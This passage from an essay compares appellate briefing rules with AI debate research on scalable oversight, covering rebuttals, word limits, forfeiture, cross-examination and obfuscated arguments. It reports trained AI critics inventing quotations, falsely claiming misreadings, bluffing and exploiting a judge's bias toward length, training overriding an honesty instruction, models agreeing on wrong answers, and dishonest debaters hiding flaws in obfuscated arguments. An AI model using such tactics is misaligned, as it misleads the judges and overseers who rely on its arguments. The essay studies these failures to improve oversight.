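The proposer no longer did this when a real critic was present. The critic's best responses were specific. In one exchange, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression and gave an answer equal to about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the proposer had relied on a boundary value that no real numbers satisfying the conditions could reach. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer.

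The critic also learned to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did so by the end.

One version of the instructions required the critic to act as an "Honest Broker", whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. Another required it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics behaved the same way under both versions. The critic got almost no reward for confirming a correct solution, so training overrode the instruction to be honest.

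The override also worked in the other direction. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. Training on the judge's verdicts gradually taught it to ignore this instruction and solve the problems. Its accuracy reached roughly the usual peak, presumably because a right answer was easier to defend.

### When the rebuttal helped

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, ABA had no advantage over AB. The judge already performed well after a critique, so a rebuttal had little to correct.

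Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so it could no longer work through most problems independently and had to rely more on the debaters. Now ABA did best, AB came second and A did worst on both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy. A proposer trained with a rebuttal against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained without a rebuttal against the standard judge.

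One transcript shows how a proposer used a rebuttal. The problem was to find *x* + *y* as a fraction, given that *y* = ¾*x* and *x*^*y* = *y*^*x*. The proposer correctly found 448/81. The critic named no error, but told the judge to look carefully at a derivative in the solution and at what the proposer had deduced from it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and explained what it was for. The weakened judge accepted the answer in a few sentences.

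The rebuttal was accurate but missed a better point, that the criticism made no difference to the result. The proposer had used the derivative to show that two different values of *x* and *y* were possible, then found the values by ordinary algebra that did not depend on it. An appellate lawyer would probably have told the panel this first, and only then argued that the criticism was wrong. The transcript doesn't show whether the judge would have reached the same verdict without the rebuttal.

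Many exchanges before the weakened judge were worse than this. Critics invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The proposer learned to do the same in its rebuttals and to accuse the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than under AB. Kenton and colleagues took the improved verdicts as tentative evidence for extra turns, but admitted that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

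One possible explanation is that a denial gives the judge a reason to check the solution. A judge who reads that the solution contains a false equation may believe the claim without checking. If the proposer denies having written the equation, however rudely, the judge has two conflicting claims and can settle the matter by rereading the solution.

### Why the critic had a word limit

Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's words because it otherwise won almost every problem by writing at length. Training went similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, though at 150 the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, while the proposer's accuracy remained stable. They concluded that debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

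The limit makes some mistakes hard to expose because explaining them takes more words than making them. A solution may use a symbol in one sense at the start and another near the end, and the critic has to quote both passages, show that they conflict and explain why the conflict affects the answer. If this takes 200 words, the critic has to leave out a step, and a weak judge may not be able to fill it in. The proposer's solution has no limit, so it can contain many claims that the critic must address in one short turn.

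Length limits on briefs save the judges' time and make lawyers choose their best points. If an appeal is unusually complicated, a party can ask the court to allow a longer brief. The critic in training could not ask for a higher limit, and its limit was the same whether the flaw was a wrong sign or a subtle gap in a proof.

A court that abolished its length limits would have more to read, but there is no reason to expect one side to start winning nearly every appeal. In the debate experiment, the limit compensated for a judge that was swayed by length. If the judge didn't have this fault, designers could relax the limit and give critics room for a full explanation.

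### Choosing the best of many rebuttals

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied rebuttals without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to about 52,500 texts and $500 per problem. A weaker model judged each exchange by giving the probability that the solution was correct.

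The team then imitated the effect of training by favouring the texts that did best with the judge. In best-of-*n* selection, a program draws *n* solutions at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 50 (highest), the chance of keeping the solution with rank *k* is

(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

Each solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* is 1, but the judge's favourite has an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Increasing *n* therefore selects more strongly for solutions the judge prefers, and the team could measure whether the chosen solutions were also more likely to be right. They could do the same for critiques and rebuttals separately.

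Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy on competitive programming problems. Adding a critic prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI puzzles. These gains were larger than those from giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

The rebuttal made results worse on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The judge accepted more proofs, but fewer of the selected proofs were valid. It had to predict whether each proof would pass Lean's checker without running it, and the rebuttals evidently made bad proofs sound good. In practice a developer would run the checker, so the result is more worrying for tasks where no checker exists and a defence can sound equally expert.

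On average, selecting the strongest critiques and rebuttals made almost no difference compared with using ordinary ones written to a prompt. This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic must train along with the proposer. The results may differ because best-of-*n* selection treats each problem separately, so the proposer can't learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next. In training it can, and it may easily learn to beat a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge this limitation. Their main experiment also covered only 28 problems.

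### A correct reply in defence of a wrong answer

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how a rebuttal could mislead without containing a false statement. In the simplest version of the problem, which concerns a random walk, two points are each connected to a centre. A walker starts at the centre, moves to a random neighbouring point each time, and stops after visiting both outer points. The proposer's program gave 6 as the average number of moves.

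In the critique that most persuaded the judge, the critic claimed that the right number was 4, so the program must be wrong. The judge was almost certain that the critic was right. The program was wrong, but the right number is 5. The first move always reaches one of the points. From there, each trip back through the centre takes two moves and has an even chance of ending at the other point, so the walker needs two trips, or four more moves, on average.

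A proposer could have truthfully replied that the critic had miscalculated. A judge who took this as a defence of the program would have accepted a wrong answer. Similarly, Harlow may show in its reply that Brent misquoted a case, but this doesn't prove that Schedule F covers the south roof. The judge still has to ask what remains of the objection once the mistake is corrected.

### Why rebuttals changed so little elsewhere

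Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals left at least 94% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped. Their critics were free to agree with the proposer, and when they were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a wrong answer rather than invented an objection to a right one. A rebuttal can only defend a right answer that a critic has attacked, and there were probably few of those. In the mathematics experiment, however, the critics attacked nearly everything by the end of training, and Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so a right answer almost always needs defending in those settings.

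The value of a reply also depends on the strength of the judge. A judge that can test an objection for itself doesn't need the proposer to answer it, which would explain why ABA did no better than AB with the standard judge. But a reply doesn't always help a weak judge. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no gain from debate, rebuttals changed more verdicts without making them more accurate overall.

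The rebuttals were also less like replies, because both debaters wrote at the same time after the opening answer and critique. While the proposer was answering one objection, the critic was writing something new. In ABA, as in an appeal, the reply comes after the whole response and nothing follows it. Nobody has changed only the order of turns while keeping the judge and debaters the same, so how much of the difference it explains is unknown.

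Finally, Elasky and colleagues tested only single verdicts and said that rebuttals might still be valuable in training. A trick that fools the judge on a few problems hardly affects average accuracy at first, but training rewards it and makes it more common. In principle, a rebuttal could prevent a critic from being rewarded for a false objection before the habit spreads. The transcripts from the weakened judge give this idea little support, because critics bluffed in much the same way whether or not they faced rebuttals. The rebuttals seem to have helped the judge resist the bluffs without teaching critics to stop bluffing.

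## New points, unanswered points and concessions

Brent can't answer Harlow's reply brief, so courts restrict what Harlow may put in it. Suppose the reply argues for the first time that Brent gave up the protection of clause 14 when it repaired a similar leak on the north roof. Brent has no brief left in which to explain that the earlier leak had a different cause. Even if the argument is good, the panel would normally hold that Harlow had forfeited it by not raising it in time.

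### A late argument about a shotgun

In *United States of America v. Kevin Dewayne Leffler*, Judge Baldock (2019) explained the rule and its limits for a panel of the Tenth Circuit. Police in Tulsa had found a short-barrelled shotgun and about 42 grams of methamphetamine in the back of a car that had been reported stolen and that Leffler had been driving. A jury convicted him of possessing the gun in furtherance of a drug-trafficking crime, among other offences.

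At trial, Leffler's lawyer argued that nobody had shown that the gun worked. On appeal, Leffler argued instead that nothing connected the gun to the drug dealing. Both arguments challenged the strength of the evidence on the same charge, but the panel counted the second as a new theory, which Leffler had forfeited by not raising it in the district court. An appellant in this position can still ask for review under the plain-error test, but few mistakes are serious and obvious enough to meet it. Leffler didn't ask until his reply brief, after the government had pointed out the omission, and the panel refused to consider the request.

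Baldock gave two reasons for refusing new arguments in a reply. Such arguments are unfair to the appellee, who has no right to respond in writing, and a court that hears only one side of an argument is more likely to decide it badly. The Tenth Circuit applied the decision again in 2025.

But judges have discretion to make exceptions. They may consider a late claim of plain error if the error is obvious enough and the appellee can still be heard, and they are more lenient with people who have no lawyer. The appellee also has to invoke the rule, so if the government had not objected, the panel might have considered Leffler's argument. *A Practitioner's Guide* (2013) lists the kinds of late argument that courts refuse to hear, but notes that courts sometimes hear them anyway and suggests that these exceptions are becoming more frequent.

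In Leffler's case the rule probably changed nothing, because the panel added that the evidence against him was overwhelming.

### Giving the other side a chance to respond

A court can also fix the unfairness by letting the appellee respond. The appellee may ask to file a surreply, an extra brief that answers the reply. The government did not ask for one in *Leffler*, and Baldock accepted that this might count slightly in Leffler's favour. The court can also order supplemental briefs from both sides.

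Rule 28(j) governs the 350-word letters about newly found cases. A party can send one until the court decides the appeal, even after oral argument. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the letter must refer to a page of the brief or to a point argued orally. Harlow could therefore use a letter to cite a new decision holding that schedules prevail over numbered clauses, but not to introduce the argument about the north roof, because its opening brief does not make it.

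### New evidence in the last turn of a debate

Some debate experiments ban new evidence from rebuttals, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiment with detective stories. Software could enforce much of this ban by rejecting any quotation in a rebuttal that had not appeared in an earlier turn.

However, the ban is stricter than the appellate rule. In the roof debate, the proposer first quotes the third amendment in its rebuttal, because the critic has only just raised the heading "North Building". A court would allow this because the amendment is in the record and Harlow is using it to defend an argument from its opening brief. If the debate software rejected the quotation, the claims manager would never see page 530 and would probably decide wrongly.

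A closer copy of the appellate rule would allow new evidence for old arguments but ban new arguments, so someone would have to tell the two apart. The judges in *Leffler* could do so because they knew what the prosecution had to prove, and that a working gun and a connection to drug dealing were separate matters. A judge who did not know this might have seen the same complaint about weak evidence made twice. Similarly, a critic of a proof might first object that a step fails when *x* is zero, and later that it fails when *x* is negative. A judge who can't follow the step will struggle to decide whether the second objection is new or develops the first.

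The opponent could point out new arguments, as Brent's lawyers would. But an AI system would probably learn to call every damaging argument new, unless training penalized false complaints.

A weak judge can detect some late attacks just by comparing a critic's turns. For example, some critics learned to say a solution looked correct in their first turn and then call it wrong in their second. Holding critics to their first assessment would have stopped this trick, but it would also have silenced a critic who honestly found the mistake late.

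### What silence means

The consequences of silence on appeal depend on what a party leaves unanswered. In one Second Circuit case, the appellant, Jackling, filed a two-page opening brief that never mentioned the district court's reasons for dismissing his claims. The appeals court held that he had forfeited any argument that he had sued in time.

An appellant whose reply ignores one of the appellee's arguments gives up only the "non-obvious responses" to it, according to *Eaton v. Pacheco*, a 2019 Tenth Circuit decision that a Justice Department brief relies on. If Brent misread Schedule F and Harlow said nothing about it, the panel could still notice the mistake. A weak debate judge might not, so an honest debater would lose more than an appellant by staying silent.

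An express concession is clearer than silence. In one appeal (Fifth Circuit, 2023), the defendant, Avila, first argued that the trial court had not properly accepted his guilty plea. He withdrew the argument after learning where to find the evidence he had thought was missing. His reply brief instead challenged the order to compensate victims, and the court noted that an appellant generally forfeits an argument by leaving it out of the opening brief. Avila's concession was good evidence that the trial court had properly accepted the plea, because it hurt his own case and the judges could check it. Courts do not have to accept a concession about what the law means, since their ruling may affect other people.

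In 2019, Irving and colleagues at OpenAI, including Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, tested rules for unanswered points in debates between people. The debates were about questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

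The team therefore made the debaters list their claims separately. The opponent could object to any claim, and the first debater could challenge the objection or concede it. The judge had to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and so could accept as true any claim on which both agreed. In this format, software can easily find the claims that drew no objection, but it is less certain that those claims are true.

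Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when its opponent raises a false but minor objection. Conceding the objection would lower that chance to 85%. Challenging it would make the rest of the debate about a confusing side issue and lower the chance to 80%. The honest debater is therefore more likely to win if it concedes, but the judge then accepts a falsehood. The OpenAI team recognised this problem and wrote that they were "pretty sure" they had not given judges the right instructions.

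An honest debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. When Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, her honest side was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was mistaken but couldn't find the flaw. Under the rules, the judge had to assume that such an argument was correct. Barnes and Christiano later reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often construct arguments of this kind.

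### Cross-examining an earlier copy

A debater can also escape an objection by changing what its words mean. Suppose it claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater can defend the first count by listing 2, 3 and 5, and the second by listing 5 and 7. Each list looks right by itself, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

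The OpenAI team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the software saves a copy of the debater. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy isn't told which statement the opponent is attacking, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning. If it defines "between 5 and 10" as excluding 5, the second statement is false. If it includes 5, the opponent can show that the total counts 5 twice. The opponent can also show the judge any contradiction between the debater's answers.

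A weak judge can probably apply this rule more easily than a ban on new arguments, because comparing two short answers takes less expertise than deciding whether an objection is new. The questioning also takes little of the judge's time because it happens outside the main debate. In an idealised model where the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate without cross-examination can solve the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to the problems in NEXP, which mathematicians believe is a larger class.

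Appeals have no cross-examination, but the record has a similar effect. Leffler's lawyer chose a theory at trial without knowing what the government would argue on appeal, and the transcript preserved that choice. The Tenth Circuit also requires appellants to cite the place in the record where they raised each issue and the judge ruled on it.

Cross-examination also has problems. The OpenAI team could not copy its human debaters, so it proposed rewinding the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, but this depends on good faith. AI debaters would have to be unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of the same model, yet consistent with their own earlier copies. The team thought this game might have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone, so training might be unstable. A commenter argued that if a debater loses when its copies disagree,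 a dishonest opponent could ask a question so obscure that two copies of an honest debater would probably answer it differently.

### Points that neither side raised

Sometimes the judge thinks of an argument that both sides missed. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith*, an immigration consultant had charged clients for applications to a programme that she knew had expired. A jury convicted her of encouraging illegal immigration for financial gain. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit panel invited three outsiders to argue that the statute was so broad that it violated the right to free speech, an argument she had never made. Chin reports in *Lawyers should lawyer, judges should judge* that the panel gave the outsiders 20 minutes at the second hearing and Sineneng-Smith 10. The panel then reversed her conviction on the ground it had suggested.

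In 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the panel's decision. In the opinion, which Ballotpedia's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* quotes, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts rely on the parties to frame the issues, which lawyers call the principle of party presentation. She added that it is "supple, not ironclad". Courts must also raise some points themselves, such as whether they have power to hear the case. If Harlow and Brent turned out to be citizens of the same state, a federal court would normally have no power to decide their contract dispute, and the panel would have to dismiss it even if both sides wanted a ruling.

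The U.S. Supreme Court has since enforced the principle in other cases. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), a juror in a murder trial had visited the crime scene and told the other jurors about it. Sweeney, the defendant, argued only that his lawyer should have had the other jurors questioned. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial because of the combined failures of the juror, the judge and the lawyer. The Supreme Court reversed because Sweeney had never made that claim and the state had never had a chance to answer it. Mealey's *Supreme Court Reverses Ruling In Immigration Judges' Speech Policy Dispute* (2026) reports that the Court reversed the Fourth Circuit on the same principle again in May 2026.

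Chin points out that the government had not asked for a reversal under the party presentation principle in *Sineneng-Smith*, so the Supreme Court arguably did what it criticised the Ninth Circuit for doing. Pohlman (2022) adds that the Court said very little about its power to enforce the principle. The principle may also be easy to avoid, because courts often order supplemental briefs on issues that come up at oral argument, and a judge can raise an issue there by asking about it.

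The principle can leave an obvious error uncorrected. In *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008), which Ginsburg cited, a defendant received a 10-year sentence when the law required 25 years. The government's brief mentioned the mistake, but only the defendant had appealed. The Supreme Court held that the court of appeals should not have increased the sentence on its own initiative.

A weak judge's points are often wrong, which gives a debate designer a different reason to discourage judges from raising their own. The Qwen judge came up with its own objection when it rejected a working program that both debaters had described correctly. But if a judge finds a real error, the designer wants the judge to act on it. An equivalent of supplemental briefing would let the judge put its objection to both debaters before ruling. In the Qwen example, either debater could have pointed to the line that showed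 the objection was wrong.

### Should a debater lose a late point?

Forfeiture would give debaters a reason to make each point while the opponent can still answer it. This matters most in training, where a debater who wins by saving a misleading claim for the last turn will learn to do it again. A fixed list of issues would also help a judge who has little time.

But forfeiture can make a false answer permanent if the honest side misses something. The honest side did miss something in nearly half of the hidden-story debates that ended in a wrong verdict. A critic with a tight word limit will also have to leave points out.

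Courts accept some wrong results because appeals have to end and people need to rely on judgments. Parties also choose their own lawyers and arguments, so it is reasonably fair to hold them to those choices. These reasons mostly don't apply to AI debate. An AI debater has no client to hold to earlier choices, and its chance to respond matters mainly because it makes the verdict more accurate. So Baldock's concern about badly informed decisions applies to debate, but his concern about fairness to the appellee largely does not.

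Letting the opponent answer a late point meets the first concern without discarding the point. It is also much faster in a debate than in an appeal, because an AI system can usually write another turn in minutes, while Brent's lawyers might need weeks for another brief. The designer would still need to limit the number of answers, because each one could introduce another new point.

The claims manager, who has one decision to make, should hear the late point and the answer to it. A developer might accept some wrong verdicts in training if forfeiture taught debaters not to hold back arguments until their opponent can't reply. But the judge would have to recognise late arguments reliably, and the weak judges that most need protection from this tactic are probably the worst at recognising it.

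### When debaters may change their minds

Jiang and colleagues tested Disagreement Resolution, a protocol in which conceding is part of the procedure. Two AI models first answer a multiple-choice question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict and identifies which model has the better argument on each. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree or reach five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

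The experiment used 620 cases in which one of the two models was right and the other wrong. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard questions from over 100 subjects). In the comparison debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In "double consultancy", each argued for its answer without seeing the other's arguments.

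The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The "Better model" column shows how often the stronger of the two models was right at the start.

| Models | Questions | Better model | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPQA | 60 | 57 | 57 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | SuperGPQA | 69 | 64 | 60 | 65 |
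| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | HLE | 64 | 57 | 40 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 65 | 56 | 58 | 76 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | SuperGPQA | 68 | 55 | 44 | 66 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | HLE | 61 | 53 | 37 | 61 |

Disagreement Resolution averaged 62.1% accuracy overall, higher than both debate and double consultancy (57.0%). But a judge who always accepted the better model's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time without any discussion. This requires knowing which model is better, and it stops working when the two are equally good. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version on questions balanced so that each model was initially right about half the time. In that version, Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, with average accuracy of about 59% against 42%.

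The judge had little influence on the results. Ignoring the rare cases in which it rejects an agreed answer, its accuracy is roughly

P(both models end up right) + *q* × P(they still disagree),

where *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two conflicting answers. In debate the models always disagree, so accuracy is simply *q*. In Disagreement Resolution, neither pair of models still disagreed at the end in more than 4% of its cases, so *q* hardly mattered. The prompt told the judge to override an agreed answer if it distrusted the reasoning, but GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. In over a third of all cases, the models had agreed on the wrong answer, an outcome that Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap".

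GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves and went from the right answer to the wrong one in 36%. The models tended to report high confidence whether they were right or wrong, so the judge could not use their confidence to tell a good concession from a bad one.

Avila's concession was stronger evidence than a model's change of mind in this experiment, because Avila gave up an argument, while a model loses nothing by adopting the other's answer. Jiang and colleagues based the protocol on mediation, and an agreement between the models resembles a settlement more than a concession on appeal. If Harlow and Brent agreed to split the repair bill, the court would normally dismiss the appeal without deciding what Schedule F means, but the judge in Disagreement Resolution treats the models' settlement as the answer.

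With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues did not train any models with the protocol. If developers rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their answer, the models might learn to agree quickly on something plausible, since the judge almost never rejected an answer they agreed on.

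## Narrowing a dispute to one claim the judge can check

An ordinary appeal has three written turns, while a debate can have as many as its designer chooses. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to work out what extra turns could achieve in principle. Extra turns help most when the debaters use them to divide the question repeatedly, until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.

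### What each turn adds

Chess problems have the same structure as short debates. If White can checkmate in one move, a person who would never have found the move can still check it. A debate with an opening statement and no response works the same way, because the answer is right if some argument for it passes the judge's check. Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP, and the class of problems the judge could solve alone P.

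If White can checkmate in two moves, White has a first move that allows checkmate on the next move however Black replies. Seeing the first move is not enough to confirm this, because Black may have a defense that the viewer has not thought of. An opponent who looks for the best reply can show whether one exists.

| Turns | When the answer is right | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can work it out alone | P |
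| Opening | There is an opening that the judge accepts | NP |
| Opening, response | There is an opening that the judge accepts for every response | Σ₂P |
| Opening, response, reply | There is an opening such that, for every response, there is a reply that the judge accepts | Σ₃P |
| As many as the question needs | The pattern continues | PSPACE |

In symbols, the three-turn condition is

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*),

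where *q* is the question, *x*, *y* and *z* are the turns, and *H* is the judge's procedure for accepting or rejecting. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". To reach PSPACE, the number of turns must be able to grow with the size of the question. Most researchers believe that every extra turn makes new problems solvable, but nobody has proved it.

An idealised set of three briefs could therefore settle any question in Σ₃P. Harlow would win exactly when it had an opening after which it could answer every response Brent might make.

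This result assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power, so they find a winning argument if one exists. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure, finishes in a reasonable time and never makes a mistake. Since nobody answers the reply, the judge must be able to check it without help. Real debaters and judges don't meet these conditions. In the experiments described earlier, a third turn helped some weak judges but often changed little.

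### Dividing the question

Suppose a debater claims there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debater has to give a figure for each half of the range, and claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks only that four and three make seven. The opponent knows the figure for 9 to 16 is wrong and challenges it.

The debater then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the opponent challenges the second figure. After two more challenges, the debater is defending the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Each challenge halves the range, so four are enough for 16 numbers and 30 for a billion, and in either case the judge does some addition and tests one number.

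*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second system claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function to defend it. The second system challenges only the step that uses a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can then decide the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

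Briefs keep several claims in dispute instead of narrowing to one. Harlow has to raise every issue in its opening brief or risk forfeiting it, and Brent answers them all. Harlow may also argue in the alternative, for example that Schedule F overrides clause 14 and that, even if it doesn't, the leak had nothing to do with standing water. The panel can reject one argument and still reverse on the other.

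In the debates that Irving and colleagues describe, debaters pursue one disputed point at each turn and drop the others. A debater loses if the opponent exposes a flaw in any one of its arguments, and switching to a new argument is an admission of defeat. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find these rules unnatural. A judge may still believe one convincing argument after the opponent has discredited another.

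The rule also causes trouble when a conclusion depends on many pieces of weak evidence, because an opponent can always pick one and show that it is weak. One proposed fix is to require debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

The last disputed step may still contain words that the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one side names the lemma where it says the first mistake occurs. The dispute eventually reaches a single inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". Even without knowing these terms, a judge might see that the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept. The side that named the lemma can't then switch to another, because it has already committed to where the first mistake is.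 But Irving and colleagues expected readers to doubt that people could judge such debates reliably.

Some false claims have no false part for an opponent to challenge. Suppose a debater simulates a year of weather over Harlow's roof and makes it rain every day. Each rainy day is plausible on its own, so every step passes the judge's check, even though a year of daily rain almost never happens. Irving and colleagues found no general solution for simulations that involve chance.

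### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent can always identify which half contains the error. If it had to guess, and only one number in a billion was wrong, it would find that number about once in a billion debates.

A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps that neither can find the faulty one. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors but does not find them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can pick a number *X* and say that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but not which, because identifying it would require information about the factors.

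Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for the dishonest debater. The debater picks a statement that must be true if its claim is true, and has an even chance of being true if its claim is false. It then asserts that the statement is true and that the statement implies the claim. Both assertions are true if the claim is true, and exactly one of them is false if the claim is false.

The debater can split each assertion in the same way, turning one false claim into two assertions, then four, then eight, with exactly one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

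The team believed it could build dishonest arguments like this for every physics question in its experiments. Honest arguments looked similar. Two of them already had more than 20 claims with large parts still unwritten, and an error in any of many claims could have undermined the conclusion. In one honest argument, the largest remaining disagreement was over whether a probability was about 100% or 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

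The honest debater could say that a flaw must exist even though it can't find one, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, one side tells the judge that the steps are probably sound, the other says that one of them probably isn't, and any step the judge checks is almost certain to be correct.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only arguments the debaters have the resources to check. The corresponding class is MA, which is like NP except that the judge may use random checks. MA is thought to be much smaller than PSPACE.

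A reader commenting on their post suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand, and that each could then quote the other's unsupported statements. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down.

A brief does roughly that. Harlow has to fit its whole argument into 13,000 words, and Brent has 30 days to go through it. A dishonest lawyer can still mislead the panel, but can't hide one false step among a million. A protocol called doubly-efficient debate also avoids obfuscation by having the debater write everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that for a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

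Narrowing a dispute to one claim the judge can check is often impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* deals with cases where an AI system can reach an answer by a short computation, but the version a person could check is too long for the system to produce. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, which makes it possible to hide a flaw.

### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

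Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed which side has to find the flaw. In their protocol, a prover divides its claim into sub-claims, and an estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim, which the prover divides in the same way.

After each division, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for the claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the sub-claims. When the two differ, the prover gains for predicting the direction correctly and loses for predicting it wrongly. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability with a human judgement instead.

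Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that each is 90% likely to be true and also that one of the ten must be false. If the prover picks a true sub-claim, the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover divides that sub-claim into ten more that are equally hard to tell apart, the next error is about one point. The prover gets very little reward from errors this small, so it no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

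In the same way, a code reviewer who can't find a bug may still say that the author has not tested the program enough. The author then has to show that this doubt is unreasonable.

An estimator can also use the same method against a correct argument. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, all necessary and correct. A dishonest estimator can say that one step must be false and that each step is 98% likely to be true. It then rejects the whole proof while being off by only two percentage points on each step.

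The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The researchers describe this as erring on the side of safety.

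The guarantee against dishonest provers is that, on average over many questions, the rewards favour a prover that usually answers correctly. The protocol may still give the wrong result on a particular question. The computing power the estimator may need also rises steeply with the number of sub-claims per round. For ten sub-claims, the formula includes a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers, so developers could not run it. They would have to hope that training finds one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that it keeps up with the prover's latest strategy.

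The main theorem originally contained a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and corrected it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Checking a few citations out of many

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a later paper by four of the same researchers, describes a simpler protocol. The proposer divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims, and if the objection is correct, the proposer loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random according to a fixed rule, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

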